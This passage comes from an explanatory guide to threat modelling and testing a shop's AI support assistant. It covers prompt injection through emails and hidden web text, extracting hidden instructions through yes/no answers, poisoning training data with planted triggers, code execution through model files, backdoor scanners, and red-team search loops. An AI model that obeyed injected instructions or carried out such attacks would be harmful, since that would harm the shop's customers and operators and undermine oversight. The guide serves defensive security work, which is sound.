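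| Attached photos | Anyone who sends email | Writing in the picture carries instructions | A blurred photo hides scorch marks | A dangerous appliance stays in use |
| Policy pages | Staff | An intruder rewrites the refund rules | Two versions of a page disagree | Hundreds of wrong refunds |
| Closed cases in the document search | Customers, through their old emails | An instruction in one case steers later replies | A retrieved case includes someone's address | Private data reaches a stranger |
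| Order records | The shop's software, and customers through delivery notes | A note imitates a field of the record | A search by name returns a stranger's order | A stranger learns where a customer lives |
| Refund tool (exit) | The assistant | Many accounts each claim a small refund | A time-out leads the assistant to pay twice | Losses that run until someone checks the accounts |
| Replies (exit) | The assistant | Repeated questions draw out private records | The assistant promises what the policy forbids | Theft of many customers' data |
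| Approval queue (exit) | The assistant writes summaries and staff decide | A flood of requests wears staff down | A summary omits a report of smoke | Fire |
| Ratings | Customers | A group rewards generous replies | Honest customers rate refunds above correct refusals | The next version refunds almost anyone |

The shop might think of its assistant as having one inbox, but customers or strangers control at least part of seven rows.

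A model's outputs need as much care as its inputs, because an attacker can learn from what the system does as well as from what it writes. Brauchler describes an application that tells users only whether a joke is funny. An attacker submits a "joke" that asks the model to answer "funny" if its hidden instructions begin with a letter between A and M. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, enough to identify one letter of the alphabet. If the shop replaced free-text replies with two standard replies, the choice between them would still give the attacker one yes-or-no answer per email, and about 20 emails could extract a six-digit order number. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, but the attacker can repeat the question.

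Each row then needs a threat model. For the email text, the attacker might be a stranger who wants money and has no order or staff account. This attacker doesn't know the standing instructions but can write from any number of new addresses and sees every reply. For the closed cases, the attacker is someone who has already written to the shop and must wait for a later email to bring up the planted case. That attacker never sees the resulting reply, so improving the attack by trial and error is much harder. A supplier who plants a backdoor knows the weights thoroughly but may know nothing about the shop's tools. For the accident column, the analyst describes conditions instead of a person, such as a week when two versions of the returns policy are online.

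Writing these out can expose weak limits. A $50 cap on each refund limits the loss from a single fraud, but an attacker who controls 200 customer accounts could collect $10,000 in a day. The shop also needs a cap on the daily total.

Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by the harm they could do, and using likelihood only to choose the kind of response, because an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. At this shop it would happen about once in 500 days. A fire still deserves attention before a duplicated refund, and the map can put them in that order without numerical severity scores.

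### What the catalogues contribute

An analyst who fills in such a table from memory will forget things, but several published lists can help. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and the analyst checks every part of the diagram for all six. An analyst checking for spoofing will soon find a fault that has nothing to do with machine learning. If the shop identifies customers by the sender's address, an attacker can forge that address, set a different one for replies and read the answer. Repudiation is when someone denies an action and nobody can prove they did it, so checking for it leads the analyst to refunds that staff cannot trace to the text that caused them.

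The security blog post *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, from Embrace The Red, applies STRIDE to a small image classifier that recognises huskies. Microsoft's diagramming tool generated 96 threats. Many were repetitive, and engineers commonly complain about the noise, but the blogger values the tool for raising issues that people forget. The post arrives at nine threats to turn into attacks, including one in which somebody alters the model file and denies it.

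STRIDE fits less well when an attacker simply sends the classifier an altered picture. The blogger calls this spoofing in the body of the post and tampering in the appendix. The Shostack + Friends Blog also calls it tampering, while Microsoft's 2019 guidance compares one variant to elevation of privilege and another to a temporary denial of service. Together, the three sources put closely related attacks into four of the six categories. This inconsistency matters because analysts may not list the attack at all. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, a STRIDE analysis would not generally find such attacks unless the analysts had special training.

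Microsoft's 2019 guidance supplements STRIDE with attacks specific to machine learning and a long list of review questions. One question is how a team would know if the model's outputs were wrong but caused no errors. The shop has this problem because a polite email that misstates the returns policy looks like any other. Another is whether the team could go back to an earlier model if someone contaminated the training data. The Shostack + Friends Blog suggests putting such questions in the future tense and asking them during design. It also found very little about bias in the guidance.

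STRIDE's categories aren't meant for accidents. To fill in the accidents column, the analyst can use Microsoft's later advice, which describes people who overestimate a system, use it for tasks it wasn't designed for, or accept its mistakes because the design makes them hard to spot. It also covers the risk that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. For example, a customer writing in a second language might say that a kettle "bites", meaning it gives shocks, and get a reply about returning unwanted goods.

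MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on machine-learning systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ATLAS attack sequence begins before the attacker touches the target, with searches of the victim's technical blogs and research papers and the acquisition of attack tools. The shop's table omits a threat from this early stage. If an employee has written a blog post that names the downloaded model, an attacker can download it too and practise in private, which Brauchler lists as offline environment replication. The shop's logs would show only the attempts that came after the practice.

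The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, lists attackers' goals. Its misuse category adds people who aren't seeking a refund. They might email their homework to the shop for the model to do, and the shop would pay for the computing.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes short lists of leading risks that a team can work through in an afternoon, with separate lists for machine learning, language-model applications and agents. OpenAI's advice to companies that deploy agents cites the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* and the entry on excessive agency in the 2025 list for language models. Brauchler uses "excessive agency" to mean that a model can reach things the user's own account cannot. The shop's order search has this fault if it accepts any order number. The fix is for the software to confirm which customer is writing and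 then limit each search to that customer's orders.

### The model as asset, control and threat actor

Most of these lists treat the model as something to protect, but Brauchler gives it three roles. It is an asset because an attacker may want its weights, its computing power or secrets in its instructions. It is a control when the shop relies on it to enforce a rule, such as a standing instruction to refuse refunds outside the policy. It is a potential threat actor because anyone who can get text into the prompt may be able to direct it. He concludes that designers should deny a model any access they would deny an attacker.

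The last two roles conflict because an assistant that may end up acting for an attacker cannot also be the safeguard against that attacker. The analyst should therefore record no barrier wherever the map shows only a sentence in the standing instructions.

The remedy is to move the rule into ordinary code where possible. Brauchler imagines a model that decides when a factory is dangerous enough to shut down. Engineers can keep the model and add simple checks that stop the machines under known dangerous conditions, whatever the model outputs. These checks work equally well whether the model has been manipulated or is simply wrong. The shop's code can likewise check the date of an order and whether it has already been refunded. The code can't check whether the kettle arrived broken, so that decision is still left to the model, and the limits on refunds have to contain the damage from bad decisions.

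Brauchler also proposes splitting the work between two models. One takes requests from a trusted user and can use tools. The other has no tools and summarises untrusted material, such as product reviews, and the software shows the summary to the user but not to the first model. This suits reviews because the trusted user and the untrusted reviewers are different people. In the shop's case, however, the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted material. A model without tools could instead turn each email into a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and code could act on the form. An attacker could still get false details onto the form, but not new instructions. Brauchler says the split does not solve the problem in every application.

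### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some dangers appear only when the analyst looks at several rows together. Willison names three abilities that make an agent an easy target for data theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some means of sending information out. The attacker puts instructions in the text, and the model follows them by fetching the private data and sending it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities.

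GitHub's official connector for agents was a single tool that could read private code and public bug reports, which an attacker can file, and could publish proposed changes containing what it had read. Outward channels are often less obvious. A request to load an image is enough, because the image's address can include stolen text. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration against Google's Antigravity programming tool. A web page contained instructions in letters one pixel high, which led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser. Vendors have usually fixed such faults by closing the outward channel, but they can't do that for a customer who combines tools from different suppliers.

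Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a broader version of this observation into a design rule. In any one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If the task requires all three, it needs human supervision or another reliable check. The support assistant has all three, and giving one up would be a significant loss.

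| Property to remove | What the shop would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read email only from known, trusted senders | Most customers get no service |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Remove order searches and refunds | The assistant can answer only general questions |
| Outside effects | Have staff approve every reply and refund | At two minutes each, about 67 hours of work a day |

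A narrower design keeps more of the service. The assistant could search only the writer's own orders, reply only to the address on those orders, and lose access to closed cases. Read strictly, this design would still have all three properties, but the assistant could send stolen data only to its owner.

The refund tool remains a problem. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's version of the rule because it covers agents that can change things, while his own covers only data theft. Posting on a discussion site as simonw (2025), he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays refunds has only these two properties if the analyst doesn't count the payment system as sensitive. If the analyst does,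 the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. The shop should count the payment system as sensitive, because otherwise the rule would permit an agent that strangers can persuade to pay them.

The rule is a quick test for one kind of row in the map. Meta says it does not deal with agents' mistakes, so an assistant that passes can still pay the same refund twice. Meta also says that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user approves a warning without reading it.

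### When induced behaviour counts as penetration

Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Testers usually prove they succeeded by showing access they should not have, such as an administrator's account or a copy of a private file. Someone who talks an AI assistant into an undeserved refund leaves no such proof, since every account and program may be intact.

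In July 2026 Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed counting such a result as penetration. They set four conditions:

- The attacker has a feasible path to the system's behaviour.
- The tester has defined a threat model.
- The tester can observe the resulting behaviour, and a learned model materially shapes it.
- The behaviour violates an operational objective, meaning an outcome that the system is supposed to preserve even under attack.

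One example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alarms. An intruder puts up a web page with instructions for automated systems to treat related alarms as false. While investigating a serious incident, the assistant retrieves the page, downgrades the incident and fails to send it to an analyst. The intruder did this without a password for the security system and without changing the model's weights.

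The proposed test has six steps, shown here for the shop:

1. Define the objectives, such as refunds only for orders that qualify.
2. Map the behaviour that affects each objective, from reading the email to requesting the refund.
3. Identify the places where the attacker in the threat model could influence that behaviour.
4. Decide beforehand what counts as failure, and how serious each kind is.
5. Run the scenario without hostile text to get a baseline, then with it, many times, and record the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool requests.
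6. Report the whole chain from the attacker's action to the violated objective, with the success rate and a remedy.

The result falls into one of five classes. It is a confirmed penetration if the tester demonstrates the whole chain, and a conditional penetration if the chain works only under particular settings. If hostile text makes the assistant request a $500 refund and the payment software rejects the request, the finding is a behavioural susceptibility, because the attacker influenced the model but violated no objective. A wrong answer that involves no feasible attacker is a non-security failure. A result of no observed penetration applies only to the scenarios tested.

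Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer an argument and an invented example, with no measurements. Their proposal usefully makes testers connect a strange output to a harm somebody cares about, but the result depends on how the team worded the objectives. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived and gets $40 back. A human clerk would have paid too, yet the case seems to meet all four conditions, because the customer is an attacker with a feasible path and the refund breaks the policy. The shop could avoid this by requiring only that refunds qualify on the evidence available to the assistant. It would then need a separate objective for fraud, or the test would no longer cover lies.

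They also don't specify how often an attack must succeed before it counts, saying only that a moderate rate can matter when the harm is severe. They leave failures without an attacker to quality assurance. That division is reasonable for penetration testers, but an organisation that commissioned only this test would not learn about failures such as the summary that left out the smoke.

### New attacks and missing rows

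A common objection to mapping from checklists is that they lag behind current attacks, and some evidence supports this. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of models through commercial language-model services. The size of the gap is uncertain because they used a language model to extract information from the papers and ATLAS keeps changing. Microsoft's 2026 additions to its own list of agent failures also suggest that checklists fall behind.

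In August 2026, Willison discussed a case in which a safety classifier let malicious software start. A coding agent detected the software while it was running, but the classifier blocked the agent's command to stop it. A reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent had never followed hostile instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a confused environment attack. An analyst would have had a better chance of finding this threat by drawing the safety classifier as a component and asking what happens when it is wrong than by working from a list of prompt injections.

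The objection is therefore stronger against lists of attacks than against maps of places and permissions, because a new technique still has to enter somewhere and use some permission to do harm. For unattended coding agents, Willison endorses running them in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. None of these precautions requires knowing the attack in advance. The shop's daily limit on refunds would likewise hold against a new trick. But a path missing from the map is likely to have no limits, because nobody sets limits on a path they don't know about.

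The shop can roughly estimate how many entry points its map is missing by having two people draw the map separately. Suppose the first person finds 20 entry points, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, for a total of 23 different entry points. The second person found 12 of the first person's 20, or 60 per cent. If the second person also found 60 per cent of all entry points, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total, and about two are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

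The calculation assumes that the two people work independently and that every entry point is equally easy to find. Two security engineers with the same OWASP list will tend to find and overlook the same entry points, which makes the estimate too low. The shop would do better to have someone from the support desk make the second drawing, since they may know that customers type all sorts of things into the delivery notes.

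## Inspecting the data, weights and code that go into a model

The shop's map has one row for the downloaded weights and their software libraries, and another for the 40,000 past conversations the shop uses for further training. Both go into the assistant before any customer contacts it. Sending the assistant test emails reveals little about either, so the shop has to inspect them directly for accidental problems as well as attacks.

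| What arrives | Attack | Accident | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples | Wrong labels, or test cases that leak into training | Audit of the data |
| Weights | A backdoor | The wrong version of the model | Provenance record, backdoor scan |
| Model file and libraries | A file that runs an attacker's code when someone opens it | A library with a bug that such a file could exploit | File scan, trial run in isolation, updates |

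### How a few planted examples change a model

A simple classifier shows why poisoning can work with so few examples. Suppose it learns from 40,000 old refund requests, each with the label "refund" or "refuse". Take one kind of request, with *k* examples, of which *m* have the label "refund". If the classifier gives every request of that kind the same probability *p* of a refund, the usual loss for the group is

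−[ m log p + (k − m) log(1 − p) ]

which is smallest when p = m/k. The classifier learns the proportion in its examples.

Suppose careless staff mislabel 1 per cent of the requests at random. The 400 errors are spread over every kind of request, so *p* is about 1 per cent for late returns, which never qualify for a refund. Now suppose an attacker instead plants 250 late returns that all contain the phrase "as agreed with Piet" and are all labelled "refund". No honest customer has ever written that phrase, so *m* and *k* are both 250 and *p* is 1. Anyone who writes the phrase now gets a refund, even though the attacker planted fewer wrong labels than the staff made by accident.

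This is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The formula for the group uses only examples that contain the phrase, so adding a million unpoisoned requests without it would leave *p* at 1. Real networks don't separate the groups this cleanly, because all requests share the same weights. A network needs a certain number of examples to learn the rule, and later training can gradually erase it.

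*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors to work from 2013 in which Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. It also describes triggers that a search for a single phrase would miss, such as several short strings scattered through a conversation. In one attack, the trigger is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The shop fine-tunes the model it downloaded, so it could set off such a backdoor itself.

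### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control some percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

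The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest was trained on 260 billion. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

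The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and they were enough for the attack to work whether they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data, as for the smallest model, or 0.00016 per cent, as for the largest.

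Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is only a nuisance, because they could measure it without any further training. They also planted a more dangerous behaviour, but only during fine-tuning, when they taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would first have to get into the smaller fine-tuning dataset, and the team notes that nobody has studied how feasible this is as closely as they have studied the poisoning of web pages.

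The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The attack's success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

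Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents, since an attacker who can place one web page there can always make it longer. That is less reassuring for the shop, whose customers write much of its training data. If 250 conversations were enough to plant a backdoor in the shop's model too, an attacker would need to supply only 0.6 per cent of the 40,000.

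### Auditing the data

An employee who reads 500 of the 40,000 conversations, chosen at random, has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 planted ones. But a single planted record can look like an honest mistake, so counting phrases is more useful. The shop can list every phrase that occurs in at least 50 conversations and compare the refund rate with and without it. "As agreed with Piet" would stand out because its refund rate would be 100 per cent.

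Neither method transfers easily to the outside developer who trained the original model. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a training set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, someone who reads 500 at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing a poisoned one. Developers therefore depend on automatic filters. A filter could probably catch the gibberish in the experiment because it is so improbable, but fluent text with a planted phrase would be harder. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model its response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data, so even a perfect search of that data would not find the prompt.

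An audit can find accidents as well. Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, and a second person can estimate their frequency by relabelling a random sample. Leakage is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. Suppose the shop holds back 1,000 conversations for testing, but 200 of them also appear in the training data, perhaps because a customer sent the same complaint twice. If the model gets all 200 right and 85 per cent of the other 800, its measured accuracy is

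(200 + 0.85 × 800) / 1,000 = 88%

when its accuracy on new emails is 85 per cent. A model that had memorised more would gain more. The shop can avoid most of this by putting all of a customer's conversations on the same side of the split, and by testing on a later period than it trained on.

Private data can leak from the training set into the model's replies. The shop should remove names and addresses before training, because it can't delete them from the model afterward.

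### Why opening a model file can run code

A saved model contains weights and often a description of how they fit together. Many files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, rely on Pickle, the Python language's format for saving objects. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call functions by name. The functions normally make tables of numbers, but an attacker can add a call that runs a command on the computer as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has received any input. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) notes that Pickle's documentation warns against loading untrusted files.

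Files that store only weights are safer to load. But somebody still has to supply the code that describes the rest of the model, and the user has to trust that code as well.

A format meant to be safe can also fail because of a bug in the library that reads it. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a "safe mode" that is supposed to stop files from running code. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in how Keras looked up a model's components that let a file run code even in safe mode. The sharing platform Hugging Face added rules to detect such files, but weeks later some of the other scanners on the platform still missed them. An organization with the faulty version of Keras was exposed even if every file it had downloaded was harmless. To find accidental flaws like this, it needs to compare the versions of its libraries with published vulnerabilities.

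### Scanning a file and watching it run

A static scanner checks a file for known signs of trouble without running it. This is fast and safe, but it can miss a technique that nobody has described yet. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and records what the file does to the computer.

Digregorio and colleagues base their dynamic method, MOAT, on the observation that models need few operations from the computer. A library that loads a model has to read the file and reserve memory, but it doesn't need to contact a remote server. The team ran 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded the requests each made to the operating system. They checked these requests by hand and drew up a list of permitted actions for each library and phase of use. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, and MOAT raises an alarm for any action not on the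 relevant list.

The design treats loading, inference and training as separate phases, which matters because some malicious files do nothing when they load and act only when the model processes its first input. The team tested loading and inference but not training. Their prototype, RE-MOAT, has no rules for particular vulnerabilities, yet it detected all 31 attacks they built or borrowed, including four that used a weakness not yet public.

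They then loaded 77,974 real files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The team inspected only the flagged files, so the number of malicious files RE-MOAT missed is unknown. They also left out every file over 16 gigabytes and about 10,800 files that needed extra libraries.

Digregorio and colleagues compared their tool with others on 334 Pickle-based models from earlier research. The earlier researchers had counted 80 of these as malicious, after some corrections. Digregorio's team reclassified 21 of the 80 as harmless, mostly files that run a stray command to print a message. The results of the comparison depend heavily on this reclassification.

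| Tool | How it works | False alarms (new / earlier labels) | Missed (new / earlier labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans for known signs | 12.7% / 6.3% | 8.5% / 8.8% |
| Fickling | Checks instructions against an approved list | 42.5% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Refuses anything not needed to load weights | 42.5% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricts each file to what its library needs | 26.5% / 20.5% | 0% / 0% |
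| ModelTracer | Watches for a fixed list of suspicious actions | 0.4% / 0.4% | 28.8% / 47.5% |
| RE-MOAT | Watches for anything outside the permitted actions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 26.2% |

The new labels are useful for judging whether a file will harm the computer today. A cautious buyer may prefer the earlier labels, because a model file that prints a greeting contains code it doesn't need, and the same supplier could send something worse next time. The high false-alarm rate of the weights-only mode should also be interpreted cautiously, because PyTorch's developers never intended that mode to load complete models.

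One of the corrections was to the label of a harmless model that judges the mood of tweets, which the earlier researchers had marked as malicious. Four of the tools flagged this model, and under the wrong label those false positives would have counted as correct detections.

False alarms matter most to a platform that checks every file. If ModelScan's lower false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent held for the Hugging Face files, it would flag about 4,900 harmless files alongside the few malicious ones. An organisation that downloads one model has time to investigate an alarm, so it can run a strict static scan and then load the model in isolation as a test. A malicious file might detect that it is being monitored and do nothing during the test. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, although its developers know of no model file that has tried it.

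### Knowing which model it is

None of these tools checks the weights for backdoors. A poisoned model's file can be free of malicious code, because the bad behaviour comes from the values of the weights. The next step is therefore to check where the weights came from.

A provenance record states who trained a model, what starting point and data they used, and what anyone has changed since. A cryptographic hash and a digital signature help tie that record to a file. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one weight changes. The signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file with that fingerprint. Cisco released a Model Provenance Kit in April 2026, according to the references of *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

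Comparing hashes is a good defence against the most common accident with weights, which is installing the wrong version. Suppose the shop tests the third version of its assistant, but an engineer then installs the second, which was trained on an old returns policy. The second version runs without crashing and answers just as politely, so the mistake is easy to miss. If the installation software compares the hash of the weights being installed with the hash of the tested weights, it will stop the installation before a customer gets the wrong answer.

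Signatures cannot show that a model is free of backdoors, because a developer may unknowingly train a model on poisoned web pages and then sign it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, filters and monitoring, but they consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

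### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A report by Reese and colleagues concludes a programme on backdoors, or Trojans, that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020. The programme's teams developed two main kinds of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It did better in the programme's competitions as models grew, but needs much more computing power. Reese and colleagues judge that large language models have made the traditional methods obsolete, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

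Several results from 2026 are more encouraging, at least for simple triggers. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a scanner based on three regularities:

- When the trigger appears, the model's internal attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, so a tester who prompts it with the formatting markers of its chat template can get it to reproduce pieces of them.
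- Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18.

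The method depends on the trigger appearing in memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. They assumed a tester who knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. One method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate, here the share of prompts on which that behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

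The researchers had put the trigger into the pool themselves, which greatly limits what that result shows. A real tester could try every single token in a vocabulary, but a pool of 24,000 tokens gives about 14 trillion ordered combinations of three. The tester may not need the exact phrase, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted one could set off a backdoor.

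Many strings scored highly for another reason. They were jailbreaks, meaning wordings that get a model to drop its refusals without any backdoor. On one safety classifier, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues separated the two with a measure σ₁ of how strongly the input affects the link between the weights and the feared behaviour. For a candidate string *c*, they calculated

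ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Planted triggers usually brought this ratio below 0.8, while most jailbreaks did not. However, no method found every backdoor. The hardest one to find made a model hostile whenever a conversation turned to one famous person, and it needed no special phrase as a trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, revived weight analysis with a statistic that requires no comparison models and does not involve running the suspect model. On two small models, it identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight models trained to evade the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but not overall.

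A company that rents a model cannot scan its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one method for this case, ICLScan, which puts a few examples of a new trigger in the prompt among many normal examples. A backdoored model tends to adopt the new trigger, while a clean one follows the normal examples.

A backdoor may be impossible to remove even after it has been found. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components from their models, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21 per cent to between 7 and 10, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that produced hostile replies grew stronger when they deleted 90 per cent. A buyer who finds a backdoor should look for another model.

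A scan may also find triggers that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". A classifier trained on images that show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can use that shortcut like a backdoor. The shop could create one by accident if every past customer who mentioned a solicitor got a refund.

### What a clean scan proves

Suppose the shop believes, before any checks, that there is a 1 per cent chance its downloaded model has a backdoor. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate. Write *P* for that chance, *d* for the share of backdoored models that a check catches, and *f* for its false-alarm rate. If the model passes, the chance becomes

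P(1 − d) / [ P(1 − d) + (1 − P)(1 − f) ]

| Check that the model passes | d | f | Chance of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests that never contain the trigger | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Microsoft's scanner, if all backdoors resemble those in its test | 88% | 0 | 0.12% |
| The same scanner, if it cannot see half of all backdoors | 44% | 0 | 0.56% |

The first row shows why good scores on ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In ToxScreen, the backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 per cent of a clean model's. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, changed by as much as 10 per cent, but the researchers could see this only because they had trained a clean version of each model to compare. Looking inside the model during such tests may not help either, because *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and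 Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the attention patterns of backdoored models look normal on clean inputs.

The difference between the last two rows depends on which backdoors attackers choose to plant, which the shop cannot measure. An attacker who has read about the scanner will prefer a backdoor that it misses, so the third row is probably a better guide than the second. The shop should scan the model when it arrives and again after fine-tuning, because its own 40,000 conversations could have introduced a backdoor that wasn't in the supplier's model.

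## Attacking the model through its inputs

A model can pass every check on its data, weights and code and still do the wrong thing in response to a cleverly worded email. To find such weaknesses, testers attack the finished model as an outsider would, searching for inputs that make it break one of its owner's rules. Engineers fix what the testers find, and the testers search again. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) places this exploitation phase fourth of eight, after the phase that maps the attack surface.

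### How the search works

The tester first decides what the attacker wants and knows, and how many attempts they can make. For the shop's support assistant, the attacker could be the stranger from the email threat model, who wants a refund on an order that doesn't qualify and might send 200 emails before anyone at the shop notices.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the search as a loop:

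1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by how close it brings the system to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing candidates, and go round again.

If the tester recorded only whether the shop paid, almost every early attempt would score zero, and the search would have no basis for choosing which attempts to vary. The tester could instead give one point when the assistant discusses a refund, two when it looks up the order and three when it requests the payment. The search can then keep varying an email that scored two until a variant scores three.

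Write S(a) for the score of an input *a*. Whatever set of inputs the testers try,

max S(a) over the inputs tried ≤ max S(a) over everything the attacker could send

The measured risk is therefore a lower limit on adversarial risk, and a longer search or better candidates can only raise it.

The search is fastest with white-box access. With black-box access, its speed depends on what the service returns. Some services return the probabilities behind an answer, so an attacker can detect small improvements even when the answer doesn't change. An attacker who sees only the finished text has less information to guide the search. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much they would need to break it.

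The score also has to be right, because a search can find inputs that raise it by exploiting the grader's mistakes. For refunds, the tester can check the payment log, but whether a reply gives dangerous help is a matter of judgement that testers often leave to another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attack text can fool such graders, and they checked their own successes by hand.

If engineers train the model on the attacks that worked and then rerun them, a good result may mean only that the model has learned those attacks. To test the repair, engineers have to keep at least some of the attack methods out of training.

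### Small changes to an image

A simple image classifier shows how much a deliberate search can achieve. Suppose it judges whether a kettle in a photo is damaged by adding up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ of either +0.01 or −0.01. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which a person would hardly notice. Changing pixel *i* by δᵢ moves the total by

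Σ wᵢ δᵢ

Random changes of 0.02 up or down mostly cancel out and typically move the total by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darken the others by the same amount, which moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as much.

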